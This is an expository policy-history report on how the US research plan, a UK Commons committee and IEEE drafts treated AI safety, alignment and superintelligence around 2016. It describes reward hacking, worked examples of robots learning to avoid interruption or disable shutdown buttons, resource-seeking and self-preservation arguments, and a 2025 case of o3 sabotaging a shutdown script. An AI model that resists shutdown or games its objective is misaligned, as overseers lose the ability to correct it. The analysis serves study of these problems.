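The task force's principle for choosing priorities was to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund. Alignment research seemed to qualify because everyone benefits from it and the company that pays for it may earn little in return, but companies proved willing to fund some of it. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips and asking which was better. The training took about 900 answers and less than an hour of the person's time. Companies later used this method, a form of value learning, to train chatbots because it made them more helpful. They had much less reason to pay for proofs about self-modifying machines, so the principle still supports public funding for that part of the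 list.

### Safety and control in the policy report

The policy report has its own discussion of safety on pages 32 to 34. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that practitioners should not deploy an AI system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. It identified the main difficulty as the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world", where a system encounters objects and situations that nobody anticipated.

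The NSTC reprinted all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the cleaning robot as the example, and summarized them as the question of how to give intelligent machines common sense. A robot might be better than any human at detecting dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet.

A lack of common sense explains the mop example, but not reward hacking. A robot that covers up a mess to improve its score does not necessarily lack any knowledge. It could have a perfect model of what its designers wanted and still choose the action that scores best. A lack of common sense should become less of a problem as machines become more intelligent, but if the objective is wrong, a more intelligent machine may find better ways to exploit it. The NSTC accepted the paper's examples, but its explanation leaves out the problem of wrong objectives, which was the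 main concern of people like Bostrom.

The report describes an approach proposed by Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Because people could not see how AI algorithms reached their results, he thought the most effective precaution was extensive testing. Developers would list many bad outcomes and create specialised tests to rule out each one. This would catch many faults in current products, but it works only for outcomes that somebody thinks to list. The open world is difficult because some outcomes will be missing from the list.

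The NSTC hoped that AI would mature like other branches of engineering, which typically begin as a craft based on intuition, become commercial with accepted rules of thumb, and finally develop rigorous theory and professional training. The NSTC thought machine learning was still "as much art as science". Andrew Critch of MIRI had made a similar complaint to OSTP. Older branches of engineering often developed their theory after bridges had collapsed and boilers had exploded, but Critch wanted a theory before anyone ran a superintelligent machine.

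The report's Recommendation 19 called for a mature field of AI safety engineering but assigned no task to federal agencies. By contrast, two neighbouring recommendations asked agencies that used AI for important decisions about individuals to take extra care that the systems were effective and fair, and agencies that funded such systems in state and local government to review the terms of their grants. The government already used these systems, so it could act on fairness directly. But it was also a major funder of AI research, and could have asked the agencies that awarded research grants to support safety engineering.

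### The December report on the economy

The White House's third document, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016), came out on 20 December 2016 and deals with jobs, wages and inequality. Its covering letter says it is "unlikely" that machines will match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years, whereas the October letter said "very unlikely". John Holdren and Megan Smith signed both letters, and three economic and domestic policy officials also signed the second. Nobody explained the change, so it is weak evidence of a revised forecast.

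The report comes closest to discussing general AI in a box headed "The End of Work?". The box describes an argument that AI, unlike earlier technology, can replicate intelligence and so might replace most human work. Society might then need a way to distribute resources other than paying people for their labour. The Executive Office of the President called this scenario speculative and said it was included to encourage discussion.

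The box discusses what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly everything, but not whether people could control them. The report does touch on control in its list of jobs that AI might create, where it says that learning machines may need human supervisors to ensure they do not "diverge from originally intended uses". The officials expected human judgement to become more valuable as machines became smarter, because people would prefer it for settling competing priorities. That assumes the supervisors can still tell whether a machine's work is good and have the resources to check it often enough. Making this possible is the problem of scalable oversight.

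The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) proposes investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers who lose their jobs. These proposals do not depend on the speculative scenario. A web post announcing the report lists five economic effects to prepare for and does not mention general AI. The report also calls the research plan a "detailed strategy and roadmap", although the task force had written that detailed roadmaps still had to be developed.

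### The 2019 and 2023 updates

The plan outlasted the administration that published it and was updated in 2019. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) presents the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 11 February 2019 as the background to the update. The order told agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets, according to the covering text of the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). This gave the plan more weight in the budget process, but the priority covered AI research as a whole.

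The 2019 update kept the original seven strategies and added one on partnerships with industry and others. It left most of the 2016 text in place and put additions in separate boxes, so the paragraph on long-term safety and value alignment remained after a change of president and party. This shows that the paragraph was uncontroversial, but it is not evidence that anyone was acting on it.

In March 2022 comments on the plan, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI, 2022), a think tank, agreed that value alignment was an important open area of research. In support, it cited a sentence about the challenge of designing ethics and value alignment into systems. GCRI attributed the sentence to the 2016 plan, but it is not in that text and probably comes from the 2019 update. GCRI also mentioned recommendation algorithms that increase user engagement by promoting extremist political content,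 an example of the goal problem arising without a self-improving machine.

Under President Biden, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* reaffirmed the eight strategies and added a ninth on international cooperation. Its safety chapter was more direct about the long-term danger than either earlier version, and named existential risk from general AI as a remaining danger. The 2016 task force mentioned self-improving systems but did not say what might happen if they went wrong.

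In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for public comments on a new research plan. That July, its AI Action Plan directed that the research plan prioritise advances in interpretability, control and robustness, and proposed a programme on them led by the defence research agency DARPA. These subjects are closer to the monitoring and confinement on the 2016 list than to value learning. The Action Plan did not specify a budget for the programme.

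### Federal funding for alignment research

Soon after the 2016 plan, federal agencies began funding several subjects related to alignment. DARPA, for example, started programmes on AI that can explain its decisions and on safety assurance for vehicles and other machines that learn. Both subjects fit the fourth strategy, but neither programme was mainly about giving a system the right goals. The programmes also reflected DARPA's own military needs, so the agency might have funded them even without the plan.

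Seven years later, in October 2023, the NSF announced a programme closer to what the advocates had wanted. It consisted of $10.9 million in grants for research on safe systems that learn, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. This sum, which included private money, was about 1% of what the government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Richard Mallah had requested 5%, but his categories were broader than alignment, so a fair comparison would have to include DARPA's programmes and individual grants.

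Congress allowed up to $10 million for the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in the 2024 budget. The institute mostly tested and wrote guidance for models that companies had already built. This work can reveal a badly aligned system but does not by itself show how to build a better one.

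## The Commons committee's evidence on advanced AI and what its report did with it

While officials in Washington were collecting comments on AI, MPs in London were running an inquiry of their own. In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for evidence on four subjects:

- how robotics and AI would affect British jobs and skills
- whether Britain was exploiting the social and economic opportunities they offered
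- whether its funding and research would keep it at the forefront
- the social, legal and ethical issues they raised

None of these mentioned general AI or long-term risk, although the last was broad enough to cover both. One of the 12 witnesses worked on such risks, and a few of the 67 written submissions came from people who did too.

### The joint submission

Four organisations sent a joint submission: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, and the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between Bostrom's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. They suggested that Britain could best apply its expertise through a "Warnock-Style" commission, a reference to the inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s.

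Warnock's inquiry is an encouraging precedent for limiting a technology early. In 1984 it recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Scientists did not come close to the limit until 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. However, a limit in days is easy to check, while researchers did not agree on how to tell that a machine was approaching general intelligence. Warnock's committee could also study a technology that already existed, because it started work four years after the birth of the first IVF baby.

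According to the Oxford Martin School (2016), Bostrom's institute also recommended regulatory bodies in industry and government to make sure AI development was safe and responsible. It also proposed a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries. Bostrom told OSTP that summer that it would be "extremely premature" to regulate AI because of superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the regulators would have started with existing systems.

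The Future of Humanity Institute also advised governments not to assume, even implicitly, that AI's abilities had a clear upper limit. For example, a rule requiring a person to approve each of a system's decisions works only while people can understand those decisions. The institute preferred broad principles to narrow recommendations because the principles would be easier to apply as the technology improved.

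### What MPs asked about general AI

Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, raised advanced AI in the first question of the first hearing, on 24 May 2016. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records her contrasting Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was still decades away. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, replied that it was "an extremely long way away".

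Jim Dowd MP asked whether the public was afraid that people were creating something they might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, which represented public research funders, said the fears were understandable, but he thought people could put them aside if engineers showed that they could verify and validate the technology. Dowd then asked how anyone could do this for systems that keep learning. Jennings said that scientists had no general way to do it and needed more basic research, and Nelson agreed that it was a fundamental problem.

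Dowd also asked how to make sure that a system learned what people intended. Stephen Muggleton, representing AAAI, wanted engineers to be able to find exactly where a system had failed and then retrain it. That is sound advice only if the system does not resist correction.

Graham Stringer MP apologised before asking what he called "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that "we are an awfully long way away" from that, and worried that science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by it during their lifetime. When Stringer pointed out that the witnesses were not ruling it out, Nelson answered that good use and regulation of the technology would prevent such scenarios.

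The choice of film made the question easy to answer. A witness could call a self-aware, hostile weapons system far-fetched without addressing what worried Bostrom and his colleagues, which was AI with badly chosen goals.

Dowd tried again, citing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and asking whether engineers could build in an overriding ban on harming people. Nelson referred him to five principles that British research councils had drawn up to replace Asimov's laws. These are addressed to the people who design and use robots, and one states that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. That principle helps a court decide whom to blame, but it doesn't answer Dowd's question about whether the machine itself could be made to obey.

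Blackwood repeated her question about general-purpose machines at the second hearing, on 28 June. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records Rose Luckin of University College London saying that general intelligence was "a long way" off. Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford, called it "a very distant prospect". He explained that recent progress had come less from fundamental advances than from applying existing methods to narrow tasks with plenty of data. His reason is more useful than a prediction alone because other people can check whether it still holds. It would no longer hold if one system began to handle many tasks that nobody had defined in advance.

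### Owen Cotton-Barratt's evidence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave evidence on 24 May. He said that in several surveys the average expert thought AI was as likely as not to reach human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and gave it about a 10% chance of doing so in the 2020s. If those forecasts were right, many people in the room could expect to see general AI in their lifetime. He accepted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but he thought MPs should take their judgement seriously because experts knew the technology better than outsiders.

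Blackwood mentioned that Hawking and other scientists had said AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and asked whether such a polarised position was helpful. Cotton-Barratt said the outcome might be somewhere in the middle. But he thought that if AI was going to transform society, people should try to work out in advance how to make a good result more likely, even if the change was decades off.

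When Blackwood asked what the immediate questions for legislators were, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term ones and that legislators should not try to write any. But he wanted the rules they made for current systems to remain "robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities", because such rules can be hard to change later. On autonomous weapons, he said he was not sure, but suggested that letting machines decide to take lives might be a "natural bright line" that society should think carefully before crossing, even if doing so looked beneficial in the short term.

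Blackwood asked how far people were from a process that could verify that a learning system had not "learned to do something different". Cotton-Barratt knew of only a little work on the general question, and she asked whether it was too early for more research. He thought it would be for most technologies, because research is easier when there is something to study. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so large, and said the problem was mostly "that not enough people are doing it".

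Chris Green MP introduced the term "value alignment" when he asked how designers could make a system such as a self-driving car consistent with people's moral codes. Cotton-Barratt replied that many people concerned about the long term were researching that question and were still building research agendas. At the end of the hearing, he said that reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, but that he did not think anyone should assume it would be easy. He suggested that the government support academic research on the question or conduct its own studies.

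### Hawking's warning in the introduction

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee introduced general AI in the sixth paragraph of its report, while discussing translation software. It wrote that such software did not understand what it translated, and that understanding would require a general AI, which nobody had developed. It noted continuing debate about whether general AI was possible and when it might be developed. It then quoted the warning by Hawking and his co-authors against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

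The report's next paragraph is about the difference between robotics and AI. The MPs did not say whether they agreed with Hawking, explain why he was worried, or mention the dates Cotton-Barratt had given them.

Two paragraphs later, the committee observed that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them. It hoped its own inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant", and gave driverless cars as its example. Someone who thought general AI was possible could use the same reasoning to argue for early work on it, although "late enough to be relevant" is also a reason to wait.

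### Control as verification and validation

The "Safety and Control" section in the report's third chapter begins with four paragraphs on verification and validation. The MPs wrote that AI should operate as intended, without unwanted or unpredictable behaviour, whether accidental or malicious, and that methods were needed to check that it did.

The Commons committee quoted a joint response from AAAI and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC). Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds had coordinated it after consulting a selection of AAAI's members. The response called for ways to prove, test and measure a system's reliability, safety and ethical compliance before deployment.

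Other evidence in this part of the report suggests that such methods were a long way off. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, said "no clear paths exist" for checking systems whose behaviour changes over time. David Lane of Heriot-Watt University said traditional software verification could not be extended to them. Osborne thought researchers had concentrated on small improvements on well-defined problems and treated understanding their algorithms as a secondary goal, though he said they were now making progress.

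This covers part of the goal problem. The robot vacuum cleaner, for example, would pass verification but fail validation. The MPs did not distinguish verification from validation or discuss how hard it is to write down an intention. Most of the evidence they quoted was about systems that change after release, but a system that never changes can also have the wrong goal.

They finished with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they described in a sentence, and research by DeepMind and Oxford academics on what the BBC had called a "kill switch". Both dated from June 2016.

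### How a system can learn not to resist interruption

The Future of Humanity Institute identified this as a paper on interruptibility by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, one of its researchers. The paper's main example is a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. A robot that learns from its rewards may learn that going outside is not worthwhile, although nobody meant to teach it that. Another system might learn to disable its off button.

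Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward, r, and the value, Q, of what comes next. Sarsa moves the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that actually follows, and γ is the weight given to the future. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the value of the best action available in s′, whether or not the robot gets to take it.

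Suppose that carrying a box in is worth 10, returning without one is worth 0, and sorting boxes indoors is worth 6. A person interrupts half of the robot's trips, and the method treats an interruption as if the robot had chosen to return. If going outside brings no immediate reward and γ is 1, the two methods give different results:

| Method | Estimated value of going outside | What the robot learns to do |
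|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Stay indoors |
| Q-learning | The larger of 10 and 0 = 10 | Go outside |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the interruptions distort one method and not the other. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their proofs concern what a system learns in the long run and assume that interruptions leave it enough freedom to keep exploring.

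The result does not correct a bad goal, and it covers only what a system learns from being interrupted. A system might learn from other sources that it cannot finish a task once somebody switches it off. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked through maths problems. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown script. Developers train such models on text as well as by reward, so the 2016 proofs do not apply to them directly.

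The "kill switch" research was about removing a system's incentive to interfere with such a switch, rather than about building the switch itself. The MPs quoted its aim that people could interrupt a system without it "learning how to avoid or manipulate these interventions". This is the closest they came to the superintelligence argument. They did not discuss why a machine might resist interruption, or recommend funding more of the research.

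### Evidence the committee used for other purposes

The committee discussed governance in paragraphs 59 to 66. It wrote that some of AI's more transformational effects might be decades away but that others, such as driverless cars, had already arrived. It said its witnesses were clear that the ethical and legal issues "deserved attention now".

A footnote to that statement cites Cotton-Barratt. In the cited answer, he said that AI powerful enough to transform society deserved attention even if it was still some decades off. The committee used his answer to support attention to AI's ethical and legal issues in general.

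The report similarly put his remark about a "small but growing research community looking into these questions" in a different context. At the hearing, "these questions" meant whether very powerful AI would be good or bad for humanity and how to influence the outcome. In the report, the quotation follows a sentence about good governance of robotics and AI. The MPs cited the Oxford institute and the Cambridge centre, which has "existential risk" in its name, as examples of British "intellectual leadership", but did not say what either studied. They concluded that the UK was world-leading in considering the implications of AI.

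The committee also quoted Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo, transparency and medical data, and the Global Priorities Project on jobs. The committee left out his comments on alignment and the shortage of researchers. A committee has to be selective, and the quotations suited the questions it had asked, but a reader of the report would not know that he had been invited mainly as an expert on long-term risk, or that he had asked for action on it.

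### The conclusions and the visit to DeepMind

The report has eight numbered conclusions and recommendations: two on skills, four on governance and two on the robotics industry. None concerns general AI. The MPs thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but they wanted careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects to begin immediately. They listed six issues that needed continuous monitoring: verification and validation, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. The committee's press notice, which WiredGov published as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, has the same emphasis.

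An annex describes a visit to DeepMind on 6 June 2016, when Blackwood and two other members met co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. Bostrom named Hassabis to OSTP as one of the researchers who shared his concern. The annex covers DeepMind's history, AlphaGo, hospital work, ethics and safety. Under safety, it notes that AI should operate within defined constraints and mentions "safe exploration", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It does not mention general AI, although DeepMind had been founded to build it. The annex is only a summary, so someone may have raised the subject during the visit.

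Five members, including Green, attended the 13 September meeting that approved the report. Blackwood had left the committee, and the meeting was also missing Dowd and Stringer, who had asked the most direct questions about losing control. The minutes record no amendments, so there is no sign that anyone tried to add general AI to the report at that stage.

### The proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence

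The committee's main recommendation on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI" and set principles for developing and using AI. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, engineers, people from industry and charities, and members of the public. It would work closely with a Council of Data Ethics that the government already planned to set up at the same institute.

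The Commission would also advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression", where "its" refers to AI. The phrase is odd in a report mostly about present uses, because a government deals with bias or privacy by regulating how people use AI rather than how far it advances. The MPs gave no example of such a limit, and their summary leaves the phrase out. They may have meant only limits on where people could use AI.

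The MPs mentioned the joint submission's request for a commission shortly before recommending one. Their recommendation was close to what the risk organisations wanted, but they did not adopt those organisations' reason for wanting it. The innovation foundation Nesta had also argued for a Machine Intelligence Commission, with powers similar to those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

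The Commission the MPs proposed would have been responsible for the issue, but they did not specify its powers, budget or start date. As a permanent body, it would have had an advantage over Warnock's committee, which disbanded after finishing its report, because it could have returned to general AI as the technology advanced.

### The Turing Institute's letter and the government's reply

On 21 October 2016, nine days after the report came out, the Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed Commission. The committee published the letter on 3 November, and the government responded to the report on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The response took three months, although governments are expected to reply to select committees within two. None of the recommendations mentioned general AI, so ministers did not have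 to take a position on it.

The government did not create the Commission. In November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which took on part of the advisory role the MPs had in mind. The Centre belonged to a government department, not to the Turing Institute, and its first major reviews were about biased algorithms and online targeting, which have little to do with limits on AI's progress.

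### Whether the committee deferred the concern, translated it or left it out

There is a good case that the committee left out the concern about superintelligence. It quoted Hawking without comment, which did not commit it to a view, and none of its eight recommendations reflected his article. Its members knew about the subject, since they had asked about general AI at both hearings, but they gave no opinion on it.

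The committee never told its proposed Commission to consider general AI, so the Commission could have spent ten years on bias and privacy and done everything the MPs asked. This weakens the argument that the MPs did not know what to do about general AI in 2016 and deferred the concern to a body that could work it out. The argument has some support, because the Commission would have been permanent, its remit included potential developments and possible limits on AI's progress, and the MPs had just acknowledged that some of the largest effects might be decades away.

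The section on safety and control suggests that the committee treated the concern as an ordinary engineering problem. The MPs reported unintended behaviour and resistance to interruption, with a current example of research on each, and a reader could take these problems seriously without believing in superintelligence. But this approach left out the main reason for urgency. Cotton-Barratt wanted people to start work before the powerful systems existed, whereas engineers can usually improve their checks after an early product fails.

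The committee's report omitted superintelligence, restated the control problem in other terms, and left that problem to a Commission that was never set up. The committee had reasonable grounds for some of this. Most of the witnesses it asked thought general AI was very distant, and even Cotton-Barratt had warned MPs against writing definitive answers to long-term questions. But he had also told them that too few people were researching how to check and align advanced systems, and that the government could support this work. The committee could have recommended such support without deciding whether or when general AI would arrive.

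### Parliament and government since then

In early 2023 Osborne gave evidence to the same committee again, with Michael Cohen, another Oxford researcher. According to *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, they warned MPs that AI could "kill everyone". Osborne now thought the danger was worth raising with Parliament, which did not necessarily contradict what he said in 2016, since a danger can be both distant and serious.

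The inquiry into AI governance also heard from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, whose *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* suggested that Britain might need more anticipatory regulation to reduce extreme risks. In August 2023 the committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, included an "existential challenge" among twelve challenges for AI governance. It wrote that if AI might be a major threat to human life, governance had to protect national security. This statement was cautious, but the 2016 report contains no similar one.

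The government went further in November 2023, when it held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announced an AI Safety Institute. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024). A week after the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative there (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The session's chair, Greg Clark, had promised a leadership council for robotics as a minister in 2015, and the 2016 report criticised the government for never setting it up.

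The institute is close to what Cotton-Barratt had in mind when he suggested that the government conduct its own studies. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, including some that would help a model escape human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed risks such as cyber-attacks and help with making weapons. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that started with £15 million, so by then the government had taken on the goal problem and was spending public money on it.

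The institute began without any legal power to make companies give it access to their models. Science in Parliament quotes Alex Connock of Oxford's Saïd Business School, who thought the institute could only partly reduce the risk of misuse because people would increasingly be able to run language models on a laptop.

The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two centres the MPs had cited as evidence of British leadership, closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024) called his final report on it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an "epitaph". The MPs had praised the institute's work without proposing any support for it, but funding might not have prevented the closure, because it followed years of administrative conflict with the university.

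The most recent parliamentary inquiry on the subject is by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald, 2025) notes that in July 2025 the committee asked for evidence on human rights and the regulation of AI. One witness was Roman Yampolskiy, whose survey of risks from general AI had been cited in the White House research plan. He told the committee that it had "a very hard job" separating mundane issues from the existential risks of future AI. The mundane issues he named were privacy, biased algorithms and unemployment, which had all been prominent in the 2016 report.

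## The IEEE drafts and their chapter on general AI and superintelligence

In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy was also one of six members of an IEEE committee on general AI and superintelligence. The committee wrote seven pages on superintelligence for the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, most of them advice to people who build AI systems. The NSTC had covered the subject mainly in five paragraphs, and the MPs had quoted a warning about it without comment.

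### How volunteers wrote the drafts

Manufacturers follow IEEE's Wi-Fi standard because their products would otherwise not connect to anyone else's. Advice on ethics has no such built-in incentive, so a company that ignores it may lose nothing unless customers or governments object.

IEEE organised its volunteers into committees, eight of which wrote sections of the first draft on subjects such as personal data, autonomous weapons and law. Each committee divided its subject into issues and gave background and candidate recommendations for each. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the general principles committee, wrote that the timetable had been very demanding. Most meetings took place by phone, but some members met in The Hague at the end of August 2016, less than four months before the draft came out.

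### The committee on safety and beneficence

The committee on the "safety and beneficence" of general AI and superintelligence had these members in December 2016:

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon (co-chair) | Chief operating officer of MIRI |
| Richard Mallah (co-chair) | Director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, and director of advanced analytics at the software company Cambridge Semantics |
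| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Carrick Flynn | Research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Bart Selman | Professor of computer science at Cornell University |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor at the University of Louisville, and director of its cyber security laboratory |

Three of the committee's six members worked for organisations concerned about long-term risk. Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Selman had co-chaired the 2008–09 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, so the committee was not made up entirely of advocates. None was listed as working for DeepMind, OpenAI or another laboratory trying to build general AI.

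The committee relied heavily on work by its own members and their colleagues. Its chapter cites 18 books, papers and essays, not counting three Wikipedia entries, a news article and an industry group's website. Committee members wrote or co-wrote six of the 18, and their colleagues at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute wrote another eight. Some of this was unavoidable, because few other people worked on the subject in 2016. But the references mostly reflect the views of one group of researchers and don't provide an independent check on them.

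People from the same organisations also worked on other parts of the initiative. Huw Price and two colleagues from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped write the general principles. Mallah sat on the initiative's executive committee and chaired its committee on autonomous weapons, whose members included Stuart Russell and Eric Horvitz.

### Unintended behaviour in more capable systems

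The first of the committee's four issues was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. The committee measured capability by how complex an objective a system can optimise, how independently it acts, and how many fields it can work in.

This definition let the committee avoid the question of when general AI would arrive. It asked research teams to put significantly more effort into safety as their systems became more capable, which is sensible advice however long general AI takes. The NSTC had used the uncertain date as a reason to do little about superintelligence, whereas the IEEE committee tied its precautions to what a system could do. But the committee did not specify how much effort was enough or at what level of capability a team should increase it.

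The committee described the danger as an incorrect or imprecise objective, citing Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, it added that a sufficiently capable system is likely to try to acquire resources and preserve itself unless its objective explicitly discourages this. Such an objective would be hard to write, because designers would have to specify which resources and which kinds of self-preservation to discourage. They face the same difficulty when they try to penalise a cleaning robot's side effects.

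The committee recommended a "safety mindset", adapted from a 2008 essay on computer security by Bruce Schneier. Schneier's example was an ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Someone with a security mindset would notice that they could have ants sent to anybody. An AI researcher with this mindset would look for unplanned ways a system could satisfy its objective.

The committee also set five goals for all AI research teams:

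- **Safety research:** contribute to work on problems such as those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **Transparency:** build tools that show how a system reasons, and understand it well enough to be confident that it will avoid these failures, even after a rapid gain in capability.
- **Safe testing:** develop secure environments for potentially unsafe systems, including ways of "boxing" them, which the White House research plan called confinement.
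- **Graceful failure:** make sure that unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs do not cause a disaster.
- **Corrigibility:** make sure that operators can shut a system down or modify it, and that it helps them or at least does not resist.

Some of these goals do not suit "all" teams. A team improving translation software in 2016 had little reason to develop ways to contain a superintelligence, though it could have worked on transparency and graceful failure.

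For the first goal, the committee also cited a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, who modelled a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has a reason to watch the person and learn. They showed that a person who does the task as well as possible may be a poor teacher, because other actions can reveal more about what the person wants. As with other forms of value learning, the robot still needs an accurate model of how people behave.

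### Why corrigibility was hard to achieve

The committee took its definition of corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. One method they examined adds to a system's utility when someone presses its shutdown button, by an amount equal to the value it expects to lose. The system should then have no preference about whether anyone presses the button.

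Suppose a robot values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. There is a 50% chance that somebody will press the off button, and tampering with the button in any way costs the robot 1. With these invented numbers, its expected scores are:

| What the robot does | Without compensation | With compensation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a working button alone | 5 | 10 |
| Disables a working button | 9 | 9 |
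| Leaves a broken button alone | 10 | 10 |
| Repairs a broken button | 4 | 9 |

Without compensation, the robot disables a working button. With compensation, it leaves the button alone but has no reason to repair a broken one. Soares and his co-authors recognised this problem and pointed out that an indifferent system might build another system with no working button. The compensated robot meets the minimum in the IEEE committee's definition because it does not resist shutdown, but it does not help with shutdown either.

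Soares and his colleagues considered corrigibility an unsolved problem, so the committee was asking teams to ensure something that nobody yet knew how to ensure in a highly capable system. The committee was still right to include corrigibility, which the White House research plan had left off its list, because teams were more likely to work on it if they knew they lacked it.

### The difficulty of adding safety late

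The second issue was that safety may be difficult to add once a system is highly capable. The committee compared AI development to evolution, which produced brains by keeping small changes that worked. Brains are hard to understand, and redesigning one so that people could trust it with great resources and unchecked power would be very hard. Developers who improve an AI system by trial and error could have the same problem. The committee also imagined the opposite extreme, a perfectly rational and understandable system, and expected real systems to fall somewhere in between.

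The chapter recommended that, before starting, teams choose a development method that makes a system easy to align, because changing methods late may be very hard. Its example was the programming language C, which marks the end of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. C's designers chose this format because it was elegant and saved memory, but a program that copies text without checking its length can run past the memory set aside for it and overwrite whatever comes next. Attackers still exploit this weakness decades later.

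The example shows how much trouble an early decision can cause after many people have built on it. C's designers could have chosen a known alternative, but in 2016 nobody could name a development method that would make a very capable AI system easy to align. A team that accepted the committee's advice would still not have known which method to choose.

The committee wanted systems to be "safe by design", meaning that if everything goes to plan, they are safe without boxes, monitors or limits on their actions. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, but cannot because of such limits, does not qualify. The committee still advised teams to use these safeguards, but only as a backup. The White House plan listed monitoring and confinement alongside value learning, without ranking them in this way.

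Later practice has partly tested the committee's warning. Companies built the leading language models mostly by repeated small adjustments, then used people's judgements to make the models helpful and less harmful. This form of retrofitting has worked well enough for millions of people to use the models, but it has not made them reliably safe, as Anthropic's disclosures of unauthorised access in 2026 show. The experience suggests that developers can add safety late but only in part, and it does not show that another method would have done better.

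### Review boards

The third issue was that developers would face harder ethical and technical questions as systems became more autonomous and capable. The committee warned that researchers' cognitive biases could make them too optimistic about the benefits and dangers of their own work. It also said that some AI systems, or the simulations they run, might matter morally, citing a 2014 paper by Anders Sandberg on brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of a brain. If an emulation could suffer, an experiment might harm the emulation as well as the people around it.

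The committee mainly recommended that organisations set up review boards like those in medicine and social science. It wanted impartial experts with varied knowledge to follow a project from the start. The organisation would decide beforehand which events should trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible.

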